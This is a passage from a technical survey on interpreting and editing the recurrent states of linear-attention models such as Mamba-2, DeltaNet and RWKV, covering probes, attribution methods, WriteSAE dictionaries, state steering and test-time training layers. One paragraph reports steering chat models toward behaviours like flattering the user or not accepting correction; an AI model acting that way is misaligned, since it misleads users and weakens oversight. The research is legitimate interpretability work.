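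The probes may have succeeded without finding a link between name and profession. The state also holds the other listed people's professions, so the layer could make the right one decodable just by writing it more strongly. Another experiment suggests that write strength matters a great deal. When Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right phone number from the marked prompt to the unmarked one, accuracy on the unmarked prompt rose nearly to that on the marked one. In Mamba-2, these gates set both how strongly the layer writes a token and how much old content it keeps.

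Mamba-2 uses additive writes with decay rather than the delta rule. A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that decodes facts from the states of a delta-rule model. Such a study is mathematically possible, because the formula for the probe's score still holds when $u_j$ replaces $v_j$.

### Testing a candidate key

Suppose a text contains "Anna 7", and a researcher wants to know whether a particular head has stored the 7 under "Anna". She can test this as follows:

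1. Run the model on the text and save the head's state $S$.
2. Let the model continue with a cue that should call up the answer, such as a question about Anna. Record the head's query $q$ at the last token of the cue, after the short convolution and the rescaling to length 1.
3. Multiply the saved state by the query to get the readout $Sq$.
4. Apply the head's RMSNorm, multiply by the output gate $g$ from the same token as the query, and apply the columns of the output projection $W_O$ that belong to the head.
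5. Multiply the result by the unembedding and list the vocabulary tokens with the highest scores.

Steps 3 to 5 follow the direct route from readout to prediction, apart from the scaling in the model's final normalisation.

To find out what the layer wrote, she can read the state with the key recorded at "7" instead of the query. A strong readout with the key but a weak one with the query would mean that the pair is in the state but the query doesn't retrieve it.

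The vector has to come from a real context, because a token's key also depends on the tokens before it. Running "Anna" alone through the model may give a vector that matches nothing in the state. Some layers decay each key entry separately, which shifts the stored addresses, so even the key recorded at "7" matches less well over time.

The procedure always produces a list of words, even if the head has stored nothing relevant, because RMSNorm rescales weak and strong readouts to about the same magnitude. The researcher therefore needs a control, such as a query about a name that does not occur in the text, or the original query applied to the state from just before "Anna 7".

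A mixture of stored values can also look like a clear answer. The earlier 2 × 2 state holds the values $(1,\ 3)$ and $(4,\ -1)$, and the query $(0,\ 1)$ returns the mixture $(3.2,\ 1.8)$. Suppose the vocabulary has three words with unembedding vectors of length 1, and the gate and output projection change nothing. "Seven" points along the first value, "nine" along the second, and "four" along $(0.87,\ 0.49)$. Up to the common factor from RMSNorm, "seven" scores 2.72 and "nine" 2.67, but "four", which the layer never stored, scores highest at 3.67.

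Testing more candidates eventually stops yielding new information about the state. Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) prove in *ReaDy* that the readouts for a set of known queries determine the readout for a new query only if the new query is a weighted sum of the known ones. Once a researcher has tested 128 linearly independent queries on a head with 128-entry keys, she has in effect measured the whole matrix. If she tests 1,000 names, at least 872 of the readouts are weighted sums of the others, so the 1,000 results are not independent evidence, though many may still rank the right value first.

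The last step, reading the retrieved vector with the unembedding, is the least reliable because it skips all later layers. This method is called the logit lens. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied it to the residual stream of Mamba and RWKV-4 models. At every layer, it predicted text worse than a tuned lens, which first applies a trained correction for that layer. In the Mamba models, which use the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, the early layers mostly gave back the input tokens. A researcher could mistake these for retrieved values. A failed reading doesn't show that the association is missing either, because the retrieved vector may be in a form that only a later layer can use.

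### An exact account from the full record

If the researcher has recorded the keys, values and gates for every token, she can trace a readout back to individual tokens. For Gated DeltaNet and the simpler delta rule, the update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad A_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top).$$

Starting from an empty state, the first two steps give $S_1 = \beta_1 v_1 k_1^\top$ and $S_2 = \beta_1 v_1 k_1^\top A_2 + \beta_2 v_2 k_2^\top$. Each further step multiplies everything already there by the next transition matrix and adds one new term, so

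$$S_t = \sum_{j \le t} \beta_j\, v_j\, k_j^\top A_{j+1} A_{j+2} \cdots A_t .$$

For $j = t$ the product of transition matrices is empty and drops out. Multiplying by the query turns everything to the right of $v_j$ into a single number:

$$S_t q_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top A_{j+1} \cdots A_t\, q_t .$$

$a_{tj}$ is the exact weight of token $j$'s value in the readout at token $t$. In bare linear attention, it is the dot product $k_j^\top q_t$. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, call this kind of weighted sum the dual form of the memory. Computing the readout this way requires the list of stored items, whereas the original form requires only the matrix.

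The delta rule can give a value a weight that the match between its key and the query would not suggest. In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, a layer writes the value 1 under $(1,\ 0)$ and then −1 under $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, both at full strength and without decay. The weights for three queries are:

| Query | Weight of the first value (1) | Weight of the second value (−1) | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
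| $(1,\ 0)$ | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $(0,\ 1)$ | −0.48 | 0.80 | −1.28 |

The query $(0,\ 1)$ is orthogonal to the first key, but its readout still includes the first value, with a negative weight. When the layer wrote the second pair, it subtracted what the state already returned for the key $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, which included some of the first value. Because this key has a nonzero second entry, the subtraction also changed the readout for $(0,\ 1)$.

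Even with the full record, a token's share depends on what we count. If we count what remains of each token's own value, the first token contributes 0.64 and the second −0.60 for the query $(1,\ 0)$. If we count the change each token made to the state, the first contributes 1 and the second −0.96, because the second write also cancels part of the first. In both cases the contributions are exact and sum to 0.04.

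The same algebra works for whole passages. Sun, Su and colleagues divide a later state into the part that comes from the text up to token $t$ and the part $W_n$ that comes from the next $n$ tokens:

$$S_{t+n}\,q = S_t\,(A_{t+1}\cdots A_{t+n}\,q) + W_n\,q .$$

The first $t$ tokens' contribution to a later readout therefore equals a readout of the state after token $t$ with a changed query. In the two-pair example, applying the query $(0,\ 1)$ to the final state retrieves the same amount of the first value as applying $(-0.48,\ 0.36)$ to the state before the second write.

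This record grows with every token and takes about as much memory as softmax attention, so it loses the advantage of a fixed-size state. There are also many weights to inspect. The 768 value heads in Qwen3.5-9B's recurrent layers produce about 6.4 billion weights on a text of 4,096 tokens.

### From weights to the influence of tokens

Researchers first calculated such weights for Mamba. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) unrolled Mamba's recurrence in the same way and arranged the weights in a matrix with one row for each reading token and one column for each earlier token. The paper calls this hidden attention, by analogy with a transformer's attention matrices. The rows don't pass through a softmax, so the weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

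Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal with positive entries, so decay can shrink each entry's contribution to a weight but never reverse its sign, whereas the delta rule can reverse it when erasing. Mamba's weights are hard to read because each channel of a layer has its own matrix of them. A small vision model in Ali and colleagues' comparison has 384 channels, while a similar transformer has 3 heads. They average over the channels to get a single map per layer, but positive and negative weights can cancel in the average.

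*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the approach to RWKV and to Griffin, another recurrent model. Its plots show the absolute values of the weights. In such a plot of a delta-rule model, weights of 0.48 and −0.48 would look the same, although the first adds the value to the readout and the second subtracts it.

Large weights can also belong to tokens with little influence, for instance when their value vectors are short or the output gate blocks them. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) therefore trace each token's contribution through the gate, the normalisation and the output projection, and measure the length of the resulting vector. They tested this on small Mamba-2 models that had learned to copy a string of 50 tokens, where the right source for every copied token is known. Average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks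 all the right sources first, was 0.86 for their method and 0.49 for hidden attention.

Pitorro and Treviso's method is only approximate. The model's short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the state update, then appliesSiLU, a nonlinear function, to the mixture. The method instead applies SiLU to each token's part separately, which does not give quite the same total. The error more than doubled from the first third of the layers to the last third. It disappeared when they retrained a model without SiLU, with almost no change in translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard scale). They expect the method to work on DeltaNet but did not test this.

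All these weights are calculated with the keys, queries and gates held fixed, but a word can influence an answer without supplying any of the retrieved content. If a passage mentions a playwright and a composer, the words "wrote the play" in the question help determine which name the model retrieves. They act through the query, so the expansion does not attribute this effect to them.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also counts these effects. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the words under study replaced by an end-of-text token, keeping the response the same. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among the replaced words. When two multiplied quantities both change, each is credited with its own change times the average of the other. For example, if $a$ rises from 1 to 3 and $b$ from 2 to 4, the product rises by 10, of which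 $a$ receives 2 × 3 = 6 and $b$ receives 2 × 2 = 4. For the Gated DeltaNet recurrence, the method works through the changes in two opposite orders and averages the results. The words' scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the measured change.

On Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace found more of the relevant text than FlashTrace, an earlier method. For HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, each method ranked the sentences of a passage, and the top ones were kept, up to 30% of the text. This selection contained all the supporting facts for 95.8% of the questions with DeltaTrace and 58.3% with FlashTrace. Both methods did much worse when the model had to retrieve the values of eight keys. In that task, the top 10% of tokens contained 14.6% of the relevant text with DeltaTrace and 10.7% with FlashTrace.

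Liang and colleagues also deleted the highest-ranked words step by step and measured how quickly the response became less probable. DeltaTrace's ranking did better on 9 of 13 tasks, which suggests that it picks out words the model depends on. But a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5-9B use attention, and the scores combine all routes through the network, so a high score doesn't show whether a recurrent state carried the word.

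### Information that another model can use

A second model can learn to use a state even if nobody can list its contents. Sun, Su and colleagues tested this with speculative decoding, a way of speeding up text generation. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens. The large model checks them all at once and keeps those before the first mistake, so it needs fewer checks when the predictions are more accurate.

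The large model was Qwen3.8-27B, and the draft model was DSpark, which already receives some of the large model's internal vectors. ReaDy adds a reader that also queries the large model's recurrent states. For each token the draft model is about to guess, the reader computes a query and multiplies it by the saved states from chosen layers. It reduces each head's readout to eight numbers and feeds the result back into the draft model.

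The table shows averages over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and conversation. In the control, the draft model received further training but had no access to the states.

| Draft model | Tokens gained per check | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original DSpark | 4.17 | 280.4 |
| Further training, no states | 4.27 | 286.5 |
| With the states of layer 2 | 4.28 | 286.1 |
| With the states of layer 30 | 4.29 | 287.2 |
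| With the states of layer 62 | 4.49 | 300.2 |
| With the states of layers 30 and 62 | 4.53 | 302.8 |

Access to the states of layers 30 and 62 made generation 5.7% faster than in the control. The reader's extra parameters probably don't explain the speedup, because a reader attached to layer 2 brought almost no improvement. Most of the benefit came from layer 62, the deepest layer in the comparison.

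This shows that the states contain information about the coming text that the draft model did not get, or could not extract as easily, from its other inputs. It doesn't show that the information is stored as recognisable pairs. Training shaped the reader's queries only to improve the draft model's guesses, so they need not match the key of any word in the text. The eight numbers the reader takes from each head are unlabelled combinations that suit the draft model. Taking 128 numbers per head instead of eight, and raising the rank of the queries accordingly, increased the tokens gained per check by less than 0.3%.

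The benchmarks do not settle the question either, because none tests recall of particular facts from a long text. The draft model might instead pick up the topic, the style or the likely next phrase from the states. A more direct test would change one fact in the prompt, give the draft model the new states while keeping its other inputs the same, and check whether its guesses switch to the new fact.

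## What happens when a single write is replaced, deleted or added?

If a state stores key-value pairs, changing one pair should change the answers that depend on it and leave other answers unchanged. The first edits were much coarser than changing one pair. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues introduced state steering, which adds one fixed matrix to a state. They tested it on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5, after fine-tuning both for chat.

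They started from two-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or accepting correction. They recorded the state after the answer letter that matched the behaviour and after the letter that did not, and took the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{no behaviour}] .$$

Adding a multiple of $\Delta$ to the state shifted the models' answers. Steering the residual stream at the same time increased the effect slightly, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, so editing the state directly partly repeats that change.

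They also steered free text, using the difference between the states for two opposite instructions. They gave RWKV-5 the request "Tell me a story about dogs" and added the difference once, just before the response. With "Use French" minus "Write in English" at half strength, the story was in French. With "Write about hate" minus "Write about love", the dogs in the story were sullen and unwelcoming. With the difference between the styles of a text message and a novel at double strength, the whole answer was "U ok?"

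One addition was enough because the state carries it forward. In RWKV-5, whose decay matrix $D$ is constant, adding $\Delta$ to the state contributes $\Delta D^n q$ to a readout $n$ tokens later. Residual-stream steering, by contrast, repeats the addition at every generated token.

These stories are selected examples and provide little evidence about stored associations. The matrix $\Delta$ contains every difference between the two states, and writing in French doesn't depend on any particular key-value pair.

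### A dictionary of outer products

WriteSAE, a single-author preprint by Young from May 2026, edits one outer product in one head. The small size of the edit is new. State steering itself dates from two years earlier, although Young describes the paper's generation experiment as the first steering of such a state to his knowledge.

WriteSAE is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to approximate each input as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes a weight for every entry and sets all but the largest few to zero. A decoder then computes the weighted sum. Training adjusts both parts to bring this sum close to the input. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, where the entries are vectors, and hope that each entry corresponds to a recognisable feature of the text.

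Here the input is a head's state minus its average, $M$. Young's dictionary has 2,048 entries, and about 32 of them are active at a time:

$$S_t - M \approx \sum_{i\ \text{active}} c_i\, \hat v_i\, \hat k_i^\top .$$

Each dictionary entry is an outer product, like the term $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ that a token adds to the state, so an entry can replace that term. A vector from the residual stream cannot. Different sets of key-value pairs can produce the same state, and the dictionary gives one description of it based on the assumption that the same outer products recur across many texts.

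The training data are whole states, which contain everything the head has kept so far, so training doesn't require an entry to match what the current token writes.

Young trained the dictionaries on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model, as it read 5,000 web passages. Most of the results come from head 4 in layer 9, where only 316 of the 2,048 entries were ever active on held-out text. The 222 entries that best match the model's own writes have a mean cosine similarity of 0.26 with those writes, where 1 would mean the same direction. The other 94 have a cosine similarity close to zero.

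Some entries have recognisable triggers. One is active at punctuation next to the numerals in a list, and another at fragments of names that the text has just introduced. These triggers are kinds of token, so we can't learn from the second entry which name the text contained or what it said about that person. Separately trained dictionaries overlapped very little, so individual entries also depend on the training run.

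### Swapping a write for a dictionary entry

To test an entry, Young chose a token at which it had the largest coefficient, subtracted the model's own term $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ from the state, added $c_i \hat v_i \hat k_i^\top$ and let the model continue. As controls, he either deleted the model's term without replacing it or inserted a random outer product with the same coefficient. The table shows the median Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the edited and original predictions, which is zero if they are identical. All results are for head 4.

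| Layer | Positions | Learned entry | Deletion | Random entry | Learned entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned entry disturbed the predictions less than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The random control did worse than deletion, so inserting an arbitrary entry of that size does not help. The layer 9 positions come from only eight entries, seven of them from the better-matching group, but this selection seems to matter little. A broader test of 87 entries averaged 89.8%, and the other heads of layer 9 gave similar results.

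Replacing an entry with the learned one disturbed the model less than deleting it, but the disturbance remained substantial. The median disturbance was 63% lower than with deletion in layer 9, but only 27% lower in layer 1 and 29% lower in layer 17. Even in layer 9, replacing a typical entry changed the model's top prediction at 40 to 42% of positions, compared with 63 to 70% for deletion.

The divergences also seem implausibly large for a single write in a single head. A divergence of 1.09 nats is about 1.6 bits, yet when Young deleted the writes wherever a better-matching entry was active, the loss on 20 passages rose by only 0.005 bits per token. He also reports medians below 0.001 for individual entries, but doesn't explain why the pooled figures are about a thousand times larger. The ranking of the three conditions may still be right, since all three used the same procedure.

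Under the delta rule, deleting a write can mean skipping the token's whole update or subtracting only the term $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$. In the earlier example, a layer writes 1 and then −1 under the same key at full strength and returns −1. Skipping the second update would leave the readout at 1, but subtracting only its write term leaves it at 0, because the update has already erased the old value. Young's deletion control subtracts only the write term, so it compares the learned entry with a state that has lost both values, not with one that never received the new value.

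### Does the entry restore what the token wrote?

Entries that closely resemble the model's writes work hardly any better than entries that resemble them less. This counts against the idea that an entry works because it contains the same association as the write it replaces, since closer matches should then work better. In the test of 87 entries, the better-matching ones beat deletion 91.4% of the time and the others 89.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a slightly larger set, 26 entries pointed somewhat away from the model's writes (negative cosine) and still beat deletion at 91.5% of positions.

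In other models too, resemblance and successful replacement do not always occur together. The cosines in the table are medians for the better-matching group of entries in one head of each model.

| Model | Cosine with the model's writes | Learned entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.26 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12 | 0.15 | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.997 | 48.3% |
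| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.18 | 45.3% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 0.06 | 88.1% |

A rate of 50% would mean that the entry is no better than deletion. DeltaNet fails the test despite having the closest match, which is based on only six entries, while Mamba-2 passes with the poorest match. Young attributes DeltaNet's result to its state never decaying, which lets one direction build up over many tokens until it accounts for 98% of the sum of the squared singular values. The entries match this average direction but miss what is specific to the current token.

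Young expected the alignment to depend on whether a model writes outer products, and he classes Mamba-2 and gated linear attention as models that update a diagonal state. But both models add the outer product of a value and a key, so that distinction cannot explain the differences.

The failure at 4 billion parameters is not due to poor reconstruction, since the dictionary for that head described its states with lower error than the smaller model's dictionary did. Describing a whole state well is a different task from replacing one token's contribution, and Young suggests changing the training objective to reward replacement.

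An ordinary "flat" dictionary, whose entries are unrestricted 128 × 128 matrices, did as well as WriteSAE on the main head. Young used it to reconstruct the state, kept only the outer product with the largest singular value, scaled it to the size of the model's write and inserted it. This beat deletion at 91.36% of the 1,851 positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE, so requiring the entries to be outer products brings no measurable advantage on this head.

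Young's explanation is that decay leaves one outer product dominating the state, and both methods find it. If so, a replacement may succeed just by preserving a component that most readouts share, regardless of what the token wrote. Inserting the head's average write would be a good control, because it contains the shared component but nothing specific to the token.

### Predicting the change in a token's score

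Young also gives a formula for how an added outer product affects the score of a vocabulary token. To derive it, add $\varepsilon\, \hat v\, \hat k^\top$ to the state after token $s$ and let the model read the same text with and without the addition. The layer gets its inputs from earlier layers, which this edit doesn't affect, so it computes the same keys, values and gates in both runs. The later writes therefore cancel when we subtract one state from the other. The added outer product passes through the same transition matrices $A_j$ as any earlier write, so it changes the readout by

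$$\delta r_t = \varepsilon\, \hat v\, \big(\hat k^\top A_{s+1} \cdots A_t\, q_t\big).$$

Up to here the result is exact. The readout always changes along $\hat v$, and the number in brackets determines by how much. Young then assumes that $\hat k$ is nearly orthogonal to the later keys, so that each transition matrix acts on it only through its decay gate. With the row $u_w$ of the unembedding for token $w$, the formula becomes

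$$\Delta \ell_w \approx \varepsilon\; \underbrace{\alpha_{s+1} \cdots \alpha_t}_{\text{remaining decay}}\; \underbrace{(\hat k^\top q_t)}_{\text{key-query match}}\; \underbrace{(u_w^\top \hat v)}_{\text{value-token match}} .$$

The first two factors leave out later erasures by the delta rule. In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, the first value has exact weights of 0.64, 0 and −0.48 for the queries $(1,\ 0)$, $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, whereas the approximation gives 1, 0.6 and 0. The approximation can therefore miss a complete erasure, as for the second query, or a negative contribution, as for the third.

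The third factor cannot be right as printed, because its two vectors have different lengths. The value side $\hat v$ has 128 entries, while $u_w$ is as wide as the residual stream. The head's columns of the output projection, $W_O$, have to come between them. Young does include them when he chooses directions for his edits. The output gate and RMSNorm also act on the readout before the projection. For a small edit, the direct route to the token's score gives

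$$u_w^\top\, W_O\, D_t \left(I - \frac{r_t r_t^\top}{\lVert r_t\rVert^2}\right) \hat v$$

in place of $u_w^\top \hat v$. As before, $D_t$ contains the gate and the scaling factors. The bracket removes the part of $\hat v$ that lies along the original readout $r_t$, because RMSNorm discards changes in length. Even this version leaves out everything that later layers do with the change.

Young's equations are also inconsistent about which side of an outer product is the address. They add $k_t v_t^\top$ to the state $S$ but read it as $S q$. A state built this way should be read as $S^\top q$, as in the equations of Hatamizadeh and colleagues. Because the matrices are square, code with the two sides swapped would still run.

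### How accurate is the formula?

For layer 9 of the small model, Young reports a median $R^2$ of 0.98 per entry. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. He describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but in the appendix he fits its first factor by least squares, with a separate number for each combination of prompt, entry and vocabulary token. These numbers can absorb the effects of the gate, the normalisation, the output projection and the later layers. The high $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence that decay and the two matches alone predict the change. The $R^2$ is also high only for the tokens whose scores change most, and falls to about 0.05 at the 50th rank.

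In a more informative test of 2,000 single-position edits, the formula correctly predicted whether the target token's score would rise or fall in 84.6% of cases. It was much worse at predicting the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.16 and a pooled $R^2$ of −0.06, which is slightly worse than always predicting the average. $R^2$ was also slightly negative for the Mamba-2 head and the head in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

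So the formula can help a researcher choose the direction of an edit in this head, but not its strength.

### Adding and removing content during generation

In the generation experiment, Young used the direction $W_O^\top u_w$, scaled to length 1, which should raise the score of a chosen token $w$. He added it to the state at three consecutive positions, each time at three times the size of the model's own write. The model then generated 20 tokens, picking the most probable one at each step. The table shows how often the chosen token appeared among them, with 300 trials for each kind of token.

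| Kind of token | Original model | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked between 100 and 1,000 by the original model | 33.3% | 100% |
| Frequent, but unrelated to the context | 0% | 0% |
| Rare | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen by meaning, but unrelated to the context | 0% | 0% |

The edit raised the unsuccessful tokens by thousands of ranks, but they had started too low. The successful tokens were already plausible, and the original model produced them in a third of its continuations. An edit of half the strength raised that rate to 66.7%. Doubling the strength from three to six times lowered the rate to 66.7% again, probably because the edit drowned out the rest of the context.

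The 300 trials are not fully independent. The full experiment combined 30 prompts, five positions and eight target tokens, so each kind of token had only about two targets. All the rates for the successful kind are multiples of one third, so a few outcomes may have been repeated many times. Young reports no control that adds a random direction of the same size during generation. Such a control would show how much of the increase comes from disturbing the model enough to change its text.

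The experiment also takes the direction it writes, $W_O^\top u_w$, from the model's output weights rather than from the dictionary, so a researcher could compute it without looking at a state. Even a perfect result would show only that content added to the state can reach the output.

Young removed a single entry's contribution at 150 positions where it was active. This lowered the probability of the token most associated with the entry by a median of about 11%. But he had identified this token by adding up how much its probability dropped under deletion, so some drop was expected. The token also ranked around 68,000th in the vocabulary before the edit, so lowering its probability had no practical effect on what the model would write. Adding the same entry at 150 positions where it was not active had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength.

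One edit did change the style of a larger model. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B, Young amplified the ten entries in each head that were most active at sentence boundaries. Amplifying them to five times their usual activity reduced the number of line breaks in 400 generated tokens from 16.8 to 11.2, averaged over 40 prompts. Amplifying random entries to ten times the usual activity raised the number to 19.0, so the choice of entries mattered. A similar attempt to increase the number of capitalised words by editing layer 12 had no effect, and the entries there barely distinguished proper nouns from other tokens. The generation edit also failed in all 3,600 trials on Mamba-2.

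### Readable memories or editable directions?

The evidence from WriteSAE suggests that directions can be edited, at least in some heads. An entry would count as a readable memory only if it identified a particular association in the text and editing it changed the answers that depend on that association. The WriteSAE entries instead respond to kinds of token, differ between training runs, and replace writes about equally well whether or not they resemble the writes they replace.

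Editing a concept may also fail even when it can be read from the state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) looks for directions in the states of Mamba models by averaging how a small change to the state affects the model's later output. Unlike Young's formula, this average includes the effects of later layers. When the prompt asked about the US state where the Space Needle stands, the method found "Seattle" in Mamba-2's recurrent state, although the prompt never named the city. On all six kinds of task, it recovered such unstated intermediate concepts better from Mamba-2's recurrent states than from its residual stream.

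They then edited the states to replace one intermediate concept with another. For example, if the model was using "Brazil" to name a language, replacing it with "Mexico" should change the answer from "Portuguese" to "Spanish". In Mamba-2, this kind of edit produced the correct new answer in only 1 of 90 trials, despite the good readings. In Mamba-3, it worked in 19 of 90 trials, compared with 1 of 90 for edits along random directions. With a stronger type of edit, the models often named the new concept instead of answering the question about it. It is therefore easier to make a model say a word by putting it into the state than to change a fact that the model goes on to use.

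Replacing whole states can be far more reliable. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B two prompts that listed the same eight key-value pairs but asked about different keys. Just before the last token, they copied the states of three neighbouring recurrent layers from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying the states of the first three recurrent layers in the network, or of the three just before the successful ones, never had this effect. Since both prompts listed the same pairs, the copied states changed which key the model looked up, not the value stored under it.

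A direct test of a readable memory would replace one value and keep its key. Suppose a text contains "Anna 7" among other names and numbers, and a researcher has recorded the key $k$, the value $v$ and the write strength $\beta$ at "7". She could run the same text with "4" in place of "7", record the new value $v'$, and add $\beta(v' - v)k^\top$ to the original state right after that token. The readout for Anna's key should then change by $\beta(v' - v)$, and the readout for any other key should change by this amount times its overlap with $k$. If the head supplies the answer, the model should now answer "4" for Anna, and its answers for the other names should stay the same.

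## What does the state do that key-value storage does not explain?

Replacing one stored value is a useful test only if a head's output depends on which values it stores under which keys. Two groups of results challenge that assumption. Some layers perform just as well when their update moves the stored values away from their targets, and others return values that no token wrote to the state.

### Layers that work without fitting their values

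Test-time training (TTT) layers generalise the delta rule. The layer carries the weights of a small inner network $f$ instead of a matrix. At each token it takes a gradient step that brings $f(k_t)$ closer to $v_t$, then outputs $f(q_t)$. If the inner network is a single linear layer and the loss is the squared error, the result is DeltaNet. Designers usually describe the update as memorising key-value pairs, and some have used deeper inner networks and better optimisers to improve the fit.

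Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, dispute this description. They studied two designs: LaCT, in a 760-million-parameter language model and in a model that renders scenes from new viewpoints, and ViTTT, an image classifier. They report four results that they consider incompatible with memorisation:

- Extra gradient steps per token at inference fitted the pairs more closely but made both LaCT models worse.
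- Models trained from scratch with gradient ascent, which pushes $f(k)$ away from its target, did about as well as the originals.
- In the rendering model, queries and keys formed separate clusters, so the layer reads at addresses unlike those it writes to.
- Using the key in place of the query made almost no difference.

| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | Quality of rendered views | Images classified correctly |
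|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 dB | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 dB | 79.61% |
| Key used as query | 16.18 | 25.95 dB | 79.18% |

Their explanation applies to any inner network whose last layer is linear and has no bias. Such a network has the form $f(x) = S\,\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the earlier layers. A gradient step adds $g_t\,\phi_{t-1}(k_t)^\top$ to $S$, where $g_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, times minus the step size. Adding up the steps gives

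$$o_t = \Big[S_0 + \sum_{i \le t} g_i\,\phi_{i-1}(k_i)^\top\Big]\,\phi_t(q_t),$$

where $\phi_t$ is $\phi$ after the update at token $t$. This is linear attention with transformed keys, values and queries.

The formula explains why gradient ascent works. LaCT and ViTTT use the negative dot product of $f(k)$ and $v$ as their loss, so $g_t$ is a multiple of $v_t$. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of $g_t$, and training can cancel this by reversing the sign of a later weight matrix.

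Liu and colleagues also simplified the layers step by step. Updating only the last layer of the inner network lowered perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Reducing the layers to plain linear attention gave a perplexity of 16.80, a rendering quality of 25.73 dB and a classification accuracy of 79.54%, so the elaborate inner networks contributed little.

The reduction still allows these layers to store associations. The bracket is a sum of outer products, like the state of any linear-attention layer. A layer trained with gradient ascent can store $-v$ under a key and return $-v$ to a matching query. But the results show that the inner loss is a poor guide to what the layer stores and how well it works.

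### Which findings carry over to DeltaNet?

Gradient ascent would break DeltaNet's update. With the squared error, reversing the sign of the gradient gives

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,(I + \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) - \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

With a unit key and $\beta = 1$, each write turns a readout $r$ into $2r - v$, so writing the value 1 three times, starting from a readout of 0, gives −1, −3 and −7. Reversing the sign of the values corrects the last term, but the bracket still amplifies old content. A decay gate could limit the growth, but the layer still wouldn't replace old values.

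Extra gradient steps could well make DeltaNet worse even if its state is an associative memory. Taking $n$ steps of size $\beta$ on the same pair equals one step of size $1-(1-\beta)^n$, so five steps at $\beta = 0.1$ replace 41% of the old value instead of 10%. The state then fits the newest pair better but recalls pairs with overlapping keys less accurately. Liu and colleagues added the steps only at inference, so the models could not adapt to them during training. When Tumma and colleagues trained DeltaNet with an update closer to the least-squares fit over all pairs, recall improved slightly.

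Retrieval can be exact even when queries and keys form separate clusters. Every row of a DeltaNet state is a weighted sum of keys, so $Sc = 0$ for any vector $c$ orthogonal to all the keys. The query $k + c$ therefore returns the same readout as $k$, however long $c$ is.

Using keys as queries should do more harm in DeltaNet than in LaCT. Liu and colleagues explain LaCT's tolerance of this substitution by the change in $\phi$ between writing and reading, which keeps the effective key and query different. DeltaNet has no $\phi$, so at full write strength it would output only the current token's value. The layer could still recall old values by writing weakly at the tokens where they are needed, but this would restrict it considerably.

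None of the three tasks measures recall of particular key-value pairs. Perplexity can stay almost unchanged even when a layer loses much of its recall, as happened in the Gated DeltaNet with half its key entries removed. Training TTT layers on MQAR with keys as queries would better test whether they retrieve stored values.

### Letting the query influence the write

The delta rule corrects what the state returns for the key, although the layer's output depends on what it returns for the query. Park, Kim and Park (2026), in *Q-Delta*, therefore include both readouts in the write error:

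$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\big(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}(k_t + \lambda_t q_t)\big)\,k_t^\top .$$

The learned number $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the query's influence. In a 340-million-parameter model, the readouts for a token's key and query had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.07. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the query adds information. An associative memory would also produce this difference, because a token may need to store content under one address and look up content under another.

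Q-Delta's update is no longer designed to make the key return the token's value. With a unit key, $\beta = 1$ and no decay, the key returns $v_t - \lambda_t S_{t-1}q_t$ after the update. If the query already retrieves $v_t$ from $S_{t-1}$ and $\lambda_t = 0.5$, the key returns only half of $v_t$. The state is still a sum of outer products with the original keys as addresses, so Q-Delta changes what the layer stores but not the storage format.

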